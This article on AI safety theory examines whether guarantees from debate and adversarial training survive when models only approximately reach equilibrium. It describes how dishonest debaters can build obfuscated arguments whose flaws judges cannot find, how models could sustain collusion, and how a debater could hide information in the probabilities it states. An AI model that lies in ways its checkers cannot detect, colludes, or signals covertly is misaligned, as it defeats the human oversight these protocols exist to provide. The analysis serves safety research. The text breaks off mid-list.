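# Safety guarantees from training equilibria when models only approximately reach equilibrium

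## What is a training equilibrium, and what does it mean to reach one only approximately?

A training equilibrium is a state of competitive training in which no model could earn more reward by changing its own behaviour while the others keep theirs. Several proposals for making AI systems honest or safe train models to play a game designed so that, at equilibrium, the winning behaviour is also the behaviour people want. Real training has limited time and generally stops short of equilibrium, so the promised safety may not hold.

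Debate is one of the three kinds of proposal that matter most here. Two models argue over the answer to a question, and a judge rewards whichever argued better. The method is intended to make honest answers win, even on questions too hard for the judge to settle alone.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) studies predictors that compete to forecast the result of each action a decision-maker could take. Each predictor scores points only by being more accurate than the others. The paper proves that, at equilibrium, this competition removes the incentive a lone predictor has to steer the decision towards the action with the most predictable result.

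In adversarial training, an attacker produces inputs meant to cause bad behaviour, and a defender learns to withstand them. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proved that in one such game, a defender at equilibrium responds safely to every possible prompt, where "safe" is defined by the score of a reward model (an automatic scorer).

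### The original debate proposal

People can use feedback to train a model on tasks whose results they can judge, but some answers contain flaws too subtle for a person to spot. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training a second agent to point out these flaws and letting the first agent reply.

Both agents receive the question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human reads the exchange and names the winner. Training pushes each agent to raise its probability of winning. After training, the model can state its answer without a debate.

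The running example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob counters with Bali. Alice replies that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. This exchange is one path through a tree of possible arguments that is too large to show anyone. The path is good evidence about the whole tree only if both agents found their best moves. If training has not yet taught Bob to mention expedited passports, the judge wrongly rules out Bali.

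The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. They hope that, if the claim is true, both agents try to tell the truth at every equilibrium, some version of gradient descent can find approximate equilibria, and the resulting agents are about as capable as agents trained without safety measures. They also showed that optimal play between idealised agents with unlimited computing power settles a much larger class of questions than a judge could by checking answers directly.

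### Why designers reason about the end point

A player is one role in the game, such as debater or attacker. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does in every situation; a neural network's weights determine its policy. Its payoff is its average score over many rounds. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, point out that the equilibrium is between policies, which govern all debates, rather than between the moves in a single debate.

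During training, the models play a batch of rounds, a judge or scoring rule assigns the payoffs, and a learning algorithm adjusts each model's weights to make whatever scored well more likely. The models then play again, against opponents that have also changed. In self-play, which Liu and colleagues use, one network takes every role. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) instead keeps attacker and defender as separate models.

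The course of training is very hard to predict step by step. A player cannot maximise its payoff in isolation, because that payoff depends on everyone else's policy. *OpenSpiel* (2019), the paper behind a software library for research on games, treats this as the main challenge of learning with several agents. The course of training also depends on the starting weights, the learning rate and which rounds happen to be sampled. The equilibria depend only on the rules, the payoffs and the range of policies available, so a designer can study them, and sometimes prove theorems about them, before training begins.

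The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term "asymptotic guarantee" for a proof that a system will meet a specification if the training process gets enough resources, such as training time, network capacity and good human data. Its alignment team favours such proofs as a middle course between experiments on current models, which may be too weak as evidence about safety, and full formal verification, which may be too hard.

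### Matching pennies

The game of matching pennies illustrates most of the vocabulary. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then reveal it. Even wins 1 from Odd if the faces match, and Odd wins 1 from Even if they differ. This is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss.

A best response is the policy that earns a player the most against fixed opponents. If Odd always shows heads, Even's best response is to show heads too. Odd then does better by switching to tails, and Even does better by switching after it. As long as each player always shows the same side, one of them can gain by switching. But if each shows heads at random half the time, every alternative earns 0 on average, so neither can gain by changing. This is a Nash equilibrium (below, simply an equilibrium), a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can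 gain by changing only its own.

Neither player here has a dominant strategy, meaning a policy that is best whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, confessing is dominant because it gets each prisoner a shorter sentence no matter what the other does. If safe behaviour were a dominant strategy, a safety argument would not depend on how well the opponent had learned to play. Equilibrium arguments do depend on this, because they establish only that the safe policy is best against opponents who are also playing their equilibrium policies.

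In a two-player zero-sum game, each side's equilibrium policy guarantees that side at least a certain average payoff against any opponent, including opponents that never appeared in training. This payoff is called the value of the game, and in matching pennies it is 0. Debate and the game of Liu and colleagues are zero-sum by design. The game in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* need not be, because the attacker's and defender's rewards may not cancel. Equilibrium policies have no such guarantee outside zero-sum games.

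### The equilibrium gap

Suppose Even shows heads 60% of the time and Odd shows heads half the time. Both earn 0 on average. But Odd could earn 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per round by always showing tails, which would win 60% of the rounds and lose 40%. Even can't gain by switching, because every policy earns 0 on average against Odd's current one.

The equilibrium gap is the most that any one player could gain by changing only its own policy. In this example, the gap is 0.2. A set of policies is an ε-equilibrium if its gap is at most ε, so this pair is a 0.2-equilibrium. An exact equilibrium is the case where ε is 0.

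| Even shows heads | Odd shows heads | Even could gain | Odd could gain | Equilibrium gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 50% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Researchers combine the players' possible gains in different ways, so published figures may not be directly comparable. *OpenSpiel* defines NashConv as the sum of the gains and exploitability as their average. When both players show heads 60% of the time, the sum is 0.4, the average is 0.2, and the largest single gain is 0.24. Other authors use "exploitability" for the largest gain, which is called the "equilibrium gap" here.

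### Who moves first, and how far a player may look

Some games have an order of play. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits to a policy first and a follower best-responds to it. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives the example of adversarial training, where one player picks a classifier and the other then picks the noise that damages it most. Deployment follows the same order, since a developer releases a fixed model and attackers then try to exploit it.

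In matching pennies, the order of play doesn't matter if the leader can randomise. Even can announce "half heads, half tails" and Odd still cannot exploit it. But if the leader has to commit to a single face, it loses every round. Training a neural network can resemble this second case, because the payoff as a function of the weights lacks the shape (convex for one player, concave for the other) that would make the order irrelevant.

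The same irregular shape makes equilibria hard to find. In general, finding an equilibrium of such a game is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Researchers therefore often settle for a local equilibrium, in which no player can gain by a small change to its policy, rather than a global equilibrium, in which no change of any size helps. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, follows the slope of the payoff at the current weights, so it can stop at a local equilibrium even when a larger change to the weights would bring a large gain. For example, a debater might gain nothing from slightly rewording its arguments but win far more often with a different style of attack, in which case its equilibrium gap would be large even though its training curve had gone flat.

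Some games have no equilibrium in fixed choices, local or global. Jin and colleagues give the example of the payoff sin(x + y), where one player chooses x to lower it and the other chooses y to raise it. At every pair of values, at least one player can do better by changing their choice slightly.

### The last policy and the average policy

Theorems about learning in games often concern regret, which is how much more a learner would have earned with the best fixed policy in hindsight. If Odd showed heads in 60 of 100 rounds and Even won as many rounds as it lost, Even's regret is 20, because showing heads every time would have won 60 rounds and lost 40.

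Low regret matters because, in a two-player zero-sum game, if both players keep their regret low, the average of their policies over time approaches an equilibrium. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) credits this result to Freund and Schapire in 1999. Suppose neither player's regret exceeds r per round. Then against Odd's average policy, no fixed policy would earn Even more than r above its actual average earnings per round, and the same holds for Odd against Even's average policy. Since one player's earnings are the other's losses, their actual earnings cancel, so the amounts they could gain by switching from their average policies add up to at most 2r.

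With good learning rules, total regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds, according to *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (2026). Playing a hundred times as many rounds therefore shrinks the bound on average regret per round tenfold. In games that are not zero-sum, low regret leads only to a looser equilibrium, in which the players' choices may be correlated.

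Developers usually deploy the last iterate, the final policy that training produces, but the theorem applies to the average iterate, the average of all policies along the way. The average can be an equilibrium even when every iterate is far from one. Suppose each player in matching pennies best-responds to the other's previous move, starting from heads and heads. The pair goes to heads and tails, then tails and tails, then tails and heads, and back to the start. Over each cycle both players show heads exactly half the time, so the average is an exact equilibrium with a gap of 0, although every iterate has a gap of 2, the largest possible in this game.

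One could deploy the average by drawing a saved checkpoint at random for each new game, which is not the same as averaging the weights. But few developers would want to ship a model that behaves well only on average over its training history. Researchers have recently moved towards guarantees for the last iterate, and later sections cover whether large models satisfy them.

### Three claims inside every guarantee

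A statement such as "training by debate yields honest models" bundles together three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

**The equilibrium has the property.** This claim is about the rules of the game, and a proof can settle it, given assumptions about the judge or scorer. Liu and colleagues assume that a bare refusal scores zero. The defender can therefore guarantee itself zero by refusing everything, so it must score at least zero at equilibrium. If some prompt drew an unsafe response with a score below zero, the attacker could gain by sending that prompt every time, so the policies would not be in equilibrium. Hudson's proof for competing predictors similarly shows that whenever the property fails, some player could gain by changing its strategy.

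**The claim that training gets near the equilibrium** needs evidence from learning theory and experiments. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory to explain why self-play should converge stably to optimal play, and worried that debaters might cycle between honesty and lying. UK AISI also acknowledges that it still needs some reason to believe that training has reached an equilibrium when it converges. Hudson sets aside the difficulty of computing equilibria because honest reporting by every predictor is always one of them. This shows that a good equilibrium exists, but not that training reaches it.

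A safety guarantee can hold near equilibrium if the equilibrium gap is within the guarantee's tolerance, which is the largest gap at which it still holds. In matching pennies, suppose we want Even to show heads between 45% and 55% of the time, and Odd plays half and half. When Even shows heads 55% of the time, Odd could gain 0.1 by changing strategy, so the tolerance is 0.1. If Even shows heads 60% of the time, the gap is 0.2, which is outside the tolerance. Working out what a payoff gap implies about behaviour is easy in matching pennies but hard in debate. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters near equilibrium would sometimes miss arguments without trying to mislead anyone, but called this hope "far from a solid argument".

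Liu and colleagues grant that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice and argue from the "theoretical endpoint" of training, which leaves open how close training gets to that endpoint and whether that is close enough. Buhl and colleagues instead require that, in any approximate equilibrium, the system make mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases. That fraction measures how often the system is wrong, while the equilibrium gap measures lost payoff, and either can be small without the harm being small. For example, a debater that gives one false answer in ten thousand loses almost no payoff, even if that answer is the one someone acts on.

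## When does being near an equilibrium preserve its good properties?

The equilibrium gap measures payoff, but most safety guarantees concern behaviour. While guarantees about payoff weaken gradually as the gap grows, a guarantee about behaviour carries over to a near-equilibrium only if that behaviour is linked to payoff. Otherwise, policies with even a tiny gap can behave nothing like the equilibrium policies.

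### What a policy still secures

If two policies form an ε-equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game with value v to the first player, then the first player's policy earns at least v − 2ε on average against any opponent.

The first player could earn at least v against its current opponent by switching to an equilibrium policy. Switching can gain it at most ε, so it already earns at least v − ε. The opponent can also gain at most ε by switching, and the first player loses whatever the opponent gains. So no opponent can push the first player below v − 2ε. The same reasoning applies to the second player.

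A simple game shows that the factor of two is necessary. Suppose a defender can play carefully and score 0 against any attack, or play carelessly and score −1 against a mild attack and −2 against a severe one. The value v of this game is 0. If the defender is careless and the attacker has learned only the mild attack, each could gain 1 by switching, so the gap ε is 1. The defender scores −1 in training, but after deployment it may meet the severe attack and score −2, which equals v − 2ε. Half of this shortfall comes from the defender's careless play, and the other half from a training opponent that did not fully exploit it.

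Papers on zero-sum games often call the sum of the two players' possible gains (NashConv in *OpenSpiel*) the duality gap. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (2026) shows that a duality gap of at most ε guarantees an ε-equilibrium, since neither player's possible gain can be negative. The gap also equals the total amount by which the two policies fall short of the game's value against their worst opponents. For example, if both players in matching pennies show heads 60% of the time, a perfect exploiter could win 0.2 per round from either of them. These two losses add up to 0.4, which is also the sum of the players' possible gains.

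The 2ε bound requires a gap measured over every policy a player could switch to, so a flat training curve doesn't give the ε in the bound. It also requires the game to be zero-sum. In a game where two players each earn 1 when their coins match and 0 when they differ, both showing heads is an exact equilibrium. But a player who always shows heads earns nothing if the opponent switches to tails, when choosing heads or tails at random would have secured 0.5 on average.

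### From lost payoff to broken rules

Suppose a model breaks a safety property with probability p, and each breach costs it at least Δ in expected payoff compared with keeping the property in the same situation. This Δ is the reward gap. A policy that behaved identically except that it kept the property would earn at least pΔ more. In an ε-equilibrium no change of policy gains more than ε, so pΔ ≤ ε, and therefore

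p ≤ ε/Δ.

With a reward gap of 0.5 and an equilibrium gap of 0.01, the model breaks the property at most 2% of the time. With the same reward gap, a developer who wants at most one breach in 10,000 needs an equilibrium gap of 0.00005 or less. The largest acceptable equilibrium gap is the acceptable breach rate times the reward gap.

Only the ratio of the equilibrium gap ε to the reward gap Δ matters. *The Complexity of Exact and Approximate Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2026) notes that multiplying every payoff by a constant multiplies ε by the same constant. It also multiplies Δ by that constant, so rescaling a model's rewards doesn't make it safer. We can therefore infer little about how often a model misbehaves from its equilibrium gap without also knowing its reward gap.

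The argument also assumes that the model can carry out the better policy. If a model can't tell which of its statements are false, it can't switch to a policy that leaves out only those statements. Its gap over the policies it can carry out may be close to zero even though it makes false statements all the time.

A subtler problem is that Δ has to be the payoff the model loses by a breach against its current opponents, which may be weaker than equilibrium opponents. In a zero-sum game between a claimant and a checker, suppose the claimant scores 0 for honesty, 1 for a bluff that escapes notice and −1 for a bluff that the checker catches. Checking doesn't lower the checker's score. If the checker always checks, a bluff scores 1 less than honesty. If it checks three times in four, a bluff scores only 0.5 less on average, and if it checks less than half the time, a bluff scores more than honesty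 on average.

Now suppose the claimant bluffs 2% of the time and the checker checks 75% of the time. The claimant could gain 0.01 by never bluffing, and the checker could gain 0.01 by always checking, so the gap is 0.01. Using Δ = 1 from the equilibrium analysis would give an upper bound of 1% on how often the claimant bluffs, which is half the actual rate.

In a zero-sum game, the 2ε bound fixes this problem. Let Δ be the reward a policy loses per breach against the best-prepared opponent. A policy with breach rate p then secures at most v − pΔ. It must also secure at least v − 2ε, so p ≤ 2ε/Δ, however poorly the training opponent played. With Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, this gives 2%, the rate in the example. The main difficulty in applying either formula is showing that a particular game, such as a debate protocol, has a substantial reward gap.

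### Small gaps far from any equilibrium

A small gap does not guarantee that the policies are close to an exact equilibrium, so what is true of the equilibrium may not be even roughly true of the trained models. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2010) showed that policies with a small gap can be about as far from equilibrium as possible. The converse does hold. In two-player games with payoffs between 0 and 1, policies within distance α of an equilibrium have a gap of at most 3α.

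Etessami and Yannakakis's construction is easiest to follow with four players. Squaring one half ten times in succession gives a number with more than 300 zeros after the decimal point. They built games whose equilibrium probabilities follow this kind of arithmetic, so that in the only equilibrium, one player chooses action 1 more often than action 2 by a minute margin. A fourth player earns 1 for matching that player's action, so at equilibrium it always picks action 1. If it always picks action 2 instead, it loses only that margin. The gap is therefore almost zero, although the fourth player is doing the opposite of what it does at equilibrium. With three players, the distance from equilibrium can still be almost 1, the maximum.

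For any single game, a small enough gap forces the policies close to some equilibrium, but the required gap can be extremely small. With three or more players, even a doubly exponentially small gap (one divided by two to a power that itself grows exponentially) may not be enough. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that for two-player games, the number of digits needed to write down a sufficient gap grows only polynomially with the size of the game. Even then, the required gap can be far smaller than any training run could reach.

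In two-player games, an approximate equilibrium can also be far from the exact one simply because payoff differences are small. *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games* (2010) describes a two-by-two game in which the distance from the only equilibrium can be ε divided by a small payoff difference. If the right action beats the wrong one by 0.01, a policy that picks the wrong action half the time loses only 0.005. The ε/Δ bound applies here too, but the reward gap Δ is too small for the bound to be useful.

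In a zero-sum game with value v, a policy from an ε-equilibrium secures at least v − 2ε, even if it is far from every exact equilibrium. A guarantee about payoff therefore loses at most 2ε. A guarantee about what the model does, such as answering honestly, can fail completely, because a policy that far away may behave differently from any exact equilibrium policy.

### Collusion in a game of a hundred rounds

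*Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (Radner, 1980) gives an older example that needs no unusual arithmetic. Firms that compete over a fixed number of periods and settle for getting close to their best response can sustain collusion if the industry lasts long enough.

For example, suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds. In each round, they earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. If both follow the rule "cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever", they cooperate throughout and each averages 3 per round.

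A player who plans to break this arrangement gains 2 in the round where it first defects (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3):

| First defection in round | Gain in that round | Loss afterwards | Change in average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 198 | −1.96 |
| 90 | 2 | 20 | −0.18 |
| 99 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 2 | 0 | +0.02 |

The best available deviation is to defect in the last round, which raises the average by 0.02. So permanent cooperation is a 0.02-equilibrium.

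In every exact equilibrium, both players defect in all 100 rounds. If there were a last round in which either player might cooperate, that player could defect there instead and earn more at once, with no later cooperation to lose. So there can be no such round. Exact equilibrium play averages 1 per round, against 3 for the approximate equilibrium, and the two differ in every round. Lengthening the game leaves this payoff difference unchanged but shrinks the average gain per round from deviating, which is 2 divided by the number of rounds. With 1,000 rounds, cooperation is a 0.002-equilibrium.

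Cooperation between models would undermine several safety proposals, which need each model to profit from exposing or outscoring the other. An argument that rules out collusion at exact equilibrium may therefore fail to rule it out at a gap of 0.02. Two-player zero-sum games avoid this problem because the players' payoffs always cancel, so they can't raise their joint payoff by colluding.

### Situations that rarely arise

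The gap is an average over everything that happens in the game, so it weights each situation by how often it comes up. If a situation arises with probability r and a mistake there lowers the payoff by L, the mistake adds only rL to the gap. A model could fail every time in a situation that occurs once in 100,000 games, losing 1 each time, and its gap would be 0.00001. Training also gives the model little practice in such rare situations, so it may lose whatever skill it had in handling them.

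Even in an exact equilibrium, a player can do anything in situations that never arise under the current policies, as long as it doesn't tempt the others to change theirs. Game theorists therefore have stricter concepts. A subgame-perfect equilibrium requires best responses from every point in the game onwards, whether or not play ever gets there. A perfect equilibrium goes further and requires the policies to make sense when each player has a small chance of taking any action by mistake, so that every situation sometimes occurs. *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014) proved that approximating a perfect equilibrium of a sequential game is in the same complexity class as approximating an ordinary one. In this sense the refinement adds no difficulty, though both problems are already very hard with three or more players. It is less clear which concept suits AI systems.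 UK AISI's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* includes the question of how robust alignment proposals are to the choice of equilibrium concept, and suggests that subgame perfection may be too narrow if AI systems can credibly commit themselves in advance.

The size of the gap depends on who controls whether the rare situation comes up. If an opponent can profit by deviating to bring it about, the gap is large, however rarely the situation has occurred so far. For example, an attacker that has never tried a devastating prompt could gain a lot by trying it. If chance decides, as when a dataset supplies the questions, no player can make the situation more common, and the gap stays small.

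Deployment can change these frequencies even if no player causes the change. If some situations arise k times as often in deployment as in training, a breach rate of at most ε/Δ in training can rise to as much as kε/Δ. A model that misbehaves on one in 10,000 training questions, always on the same topic, may misbehave constantly for a customer who asks only about that topic.

### Games in which a small gap does mean nearby policies

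*On Nash-Equilibria of Approximation-Stable Games* (Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues, 2010) defines a class of games without the problem that Etessami and Yannakakis found. A game is approximation-stable, for a given ε and d, if every ε-equilibrium lies within distance d of the same equilibrium. The distance is the share of probability that a player would have to move between actions to turn one policy into the other, using the larger of the two players' shares.

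With payoffs between 0 and 1, some familiar games do well:

- If each player has a dominant strategy that beats the alternative by 1, then d equals ε.
- In matching pennies, d is only slightly larger than ε.
- In rock-paper-scissors, d is 4ε, as long as ε is at most 1/6.

In matching pennies, suppose Even shows heads 60% of the time, a distance of 0.1 from equilibrium. Whatever policy Odd chooses, the pair's gap is at least about 0.086. Someone who measured a smaller gap could be sure that both players show heads between 40% and 60% of the time.

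Larger games can require a much smaller gap to guarantee the same distance. Awasthi and colleagues also built constant-sum games with many actions and proved them stable at ε = d²/32. By this formula, guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.1 requires a gap of about 0.0003, and halving the distance requires a quarter of the gap.

Their main definition requires all approximate equilibria to cluster around one exact equilibrium. A weaker version, which *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games* also studies, allows several clusters. One example in that paper has a separate equilibrium for each of n actions, along with others that mix two actions. Any approximate equilibrium in which players use only near-best actions must be close to one of these. Under the weaker version, a small gap shows that training is near some equilibrium, but not which one. That is enough for a safety argument only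 if every equilibrium has the desired property.

Another line of work bounds distance directly in terms of the gap. For two-player zero-sum games with a finite payoff table, *Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) uses an error bound of this form:

shortfall from the value ≥ κ × distance to equilibrium,

where the shortfall is against the worst opponent and κ is a positive number that depends on the payoff table. Dividing by κ turns a small shortfall into a small distance. The worst ratio of distance to gap over all policies, which *Applying Metric Regularity to Compute a Condition Measure of a Smoothing Algorithm* (2010) calls a condition measure, is finite for every such game. But it can be enormous when two actions have nearly the same payoff.

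The linear relation may also fail when policies are more complicated than a list of probabilities. In quantum zero-sum games, each player's strategy is a matrix. *Breaking 1/ε Barrier in Quantum Zero-Sum Games* (2025) derives a linear bound for these games if some equilibrium satisfies a full-rank condition (roughly, both players' strategies use every available dimension). Without that condition, it derives a weaker bound, in which the distance to equilibrium is at most proportional to a power of the gap. If that power were one half, making the gap 100 times smaller would make the bound on the distance only ten times smaller.

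These results are hard to apply to language models. One can compute κ from a payoff table, but when each action is a long piece of text, the table would be too large to write down. A designer has a better chance of applying the ε/Δ bound, because it requires only knowing how much reward a model loses through one kind of misbehaviour, and the designer chooses the rewards.

### What low regret guarantees outside zero-sum games

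In general games, low regret guarantees a looser equilibrium called a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over combinations of actions in which no player would do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others played as before. The players' choices may depend on each other, as when drivers respond to the same traffic light. If every player has low regret over a whole training run, the distribution of play over that run is approximately a coarse correlated equilibrium.

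Coarse correlated equilibrium is a weak requirement, because it compares a player's results only with those of fixed actions. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk showed in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (2012) that such an equilibrium can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do.

In one of their examples, two players try to coordinate on A or B. Say each earns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, and each action has an inferior duplicate that counts as the same choice for matching but always earns its user 0.4 less. The duplicates are therefore dominated. Suppose the players use the inferior A together half the time and the inferior B together the other half. Each earns 0.6 per round. A player who committed to plain A for the whole game would avoid the penalty but match only half the time, and so would earn an average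 of 0.5. Neither player has any regret, although both lose 0.4 in every round. The same holds for any penalty up to 0.5.

This example is troubling for safety because low regret alone doesn't rule out a training run in which no player ever uses the safe policy, even if that policy is dominant.

Many learning rules do more than keep regret low. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk studied rules under which a player with any regret chooses only among actions it regrets not having played more. They proved that if such a player's largest regret is below ε, every action it picks is within ε of a best response to the opponent's average play. So once its largest regret drops below 0.4, the player stops using any action that is always 0.4 worse than another. The result also covers some rules outside this class, including the widely used exponential weights algorithm. But a low regret figure isn't sufficient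 evidence on its own, because the guarantee depends on which algorithm produced it.

The other reason is that the problem disappears in two-player zero-sum games such as debate. If both players have low regret, their average policies are close to an equilibrium, no matter how correlated their choices were in individual rounds. The attacker-defender game in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* doesn't automatically have this guarantee.

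### Welfare bounds that survive approximation

Some properties hold even for coarse correlated equilibria. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) studies how much worse self-interested play can be than the best coordinated outcome. It measures this by the price of anarchy, which is the total cost to all players in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost.

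His method rests on a condition he calls smoothness. Let s be any outcome and s* the best one. Suppose that each player in turn switches to its part of s* while the others stay at s, and add up the costs that the switching players would incur. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if this sum is never more than λ times the cost of s* plus μ times the cost of s. The proof is then short:

1. At an equilibrium s, no player can lower its cost by switching to its part of s*.
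2. So the total cost of s is at most the sum just described, which is at most λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s), where C is total cost.
3. Rearranging gives C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × C(s*), provided μ is less than 1.

The proof uses equilibrium only in step 1. If each of k players could lower their cost by up to ε by switching, the total in step 2 grows by at most kε and the final bound grows by kε/(1 − μ), so the guarantee weakens gradually as ε increases. The switch in step 1 is to a fixed action, chosen without regard to what the others are doing. Regret is defined by the same comparison, so the bound also covers coarse correlated equilibria and the average cost over any run in which all players have low regret, even if their behaviour never settles down.

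Suppose drivers choose routes through a network where the delay on each road grows linearly with traffic. Roughgarden shows that these games are (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, so the total delay at equilibrium is at most 2.5 times the minimum. If each driver's delay can be up to 10% higher than on their best alternative route, the bound rises to about 2.9 times the minimum.

A safety proof built the same way would be equally robust, and part of Liu and colleagues' argument for their defender is built this way. Refusing everything is a fixed policy that scores zero, so a defender with regret of at most r per round averages a score of at least −r over all of training.

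Welfare bounds have limited use here, however. Some games are not smooth for any finite λ and μ. Roughgarden's example is a network-building game in which every player suffers an infinite loss if the network is disconnected. The network can end up disconnected when one player switches to their part of a good plan while everyone else keeps their current behaviour. Games with catastrophic outcomes could easily have the same problem. A bound on total payoff is also uninformative when the total is fixed, and *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (2023) remarks that applying smoothness to constant-sum games appears to make little sense for this reason. In a zero-sum debate, the honest and dishonest outcomes have the same total payoff, so the proof has to rely on the reward gap between them.

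## How close to equilibrium must debate training get?

How close debate training must get to equilibrium depends on the rules of the debate, which determine how much more reward an honest answer gets than a false one. The first protocols (sets of rules) were designed for debaters who never miss a flaw. Later protocols allow for debaters of limited ability, but the ones that handle the widest range of questions reward an honest answer only very slightly more than a false one, so they work only if the equilibrium gap is tiny.

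### Debaters who never miss a flaw

The idealised debaters that Irving and colleagues studied can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with modest memory but possibly a very long running time.

One example is counting the prime numbers up to some large number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob points to that half. They repeat this on the half Bob chose until a single number remains, which the judge can test.

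Counting the primes up to about a million takes 20 such steps, and Bob has to choose correctly at every one, so small weaknesses in his play compound as the debate gets longer. Suppose Alice always keeps one half true. If Bob picks the false half 99% of the time, he exposes her in 82% of debates. If he picks it 90% of the time, he exposes her in 12%. If he guesses, he exposes her in about one debate in a million.

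Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) showed in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge has to read very little if the debaters are perfect. Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation, and Bob points to one step as wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer and three more bits, or about 23 bits in total for a computation of a million elementary steps. But the judge looks only where Bob points, so the judge will accept a lie that Bob can't locate.

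### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges and found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

The standard illustration uses a number x that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows she is lying, but to say which interval contains a factor, he would have to factor x. He can only guess, so the debate almost always ends at a number that isn't a factor.

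Barnes and Christiano doubted that this case would fool anyone, since an argument that depends on factoring looks suspicious. But they worried because they could build arguments of the same kind for every physics question they were studying. In these arguments, the dishonest debater supports the answer with a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater then supports that sub-claim in the same way, and keeps going. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

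Rejecting every argument that might hide a flaw doesn't solve the problem, because the judge would also reject long honest arguments. Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for their physics questions, and some had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument laid out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater.

More training doesn't help if no policy Bob could learn would find the flaw in Alice's argument. Bob then can't gain by changing his policy, nor Alice by becoming honest, so their equilibrium gap, measured over the policies they can carry out, could be zero while Alice lies. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate is trustworthy only where checking steps at random would turn up a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it fails only if many steps are false.

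### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) restricts debate to arguments that a debater can write out in full. One debater writes out every step, the other disputes one, and a human judge checks only that step. If solving the problem takes T steps, an honest debater needs only slightly more than T (on the order of T log T), even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. When the human judgements have definite answers, the honest debater always wins.

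A second version allows for people who disagree. At each step that calls for human judgement, Alice states the probability that a person would say yes. If Bob objects, the judge polls people and compares the result with Alice's figure. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time. This version requires that small errors in the individual probabilities change the final answer by at most K times as much. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but even for K = 1, settling one objection takes about 20 million of them by the paper's formula.

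These rules work even with a large equilibrium gap. A model that can choose which answer to defend wins at least 60% of the time with the right answer and at most 40% with the wrong one against a well-prepared opponent. The reward gap Δ, measured in winning probability, is therefore at least 0.2, however long the argument. By the 2ε/Δ bound from the previous section, an equilibrium gap of 0.005 would limit wrong answers to 5%.

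The drawback is having to write everything out. If each claim rests on ten sub-claims and the argument is five levels deep, there are 100,000 claims at the bottom.

Debaters also have some freedom in the probabilities they state, even when the verdict is correct. The judge accepts any probability close enough to the poll, so Alice can shift her figures slightly without losing. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) showed that a debater can use these shifts to pass on information about an unrelated matter, and that the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Even an exact equilibrium wouldn't prevent this, because the shifts don't reduce the debater's reward.

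### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) considered the other kind of trustworthy argument, which fails only if many of its steps are false. They published the protocol in 2025 and corrected its main theorem in July 2026. Alice, now the prover, answers the question and defends her answer. Bob, the estimator, only states probabilities, and he loses whatever Alice earns.

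1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob states how likely the various combinations of true and false sub-claims are.
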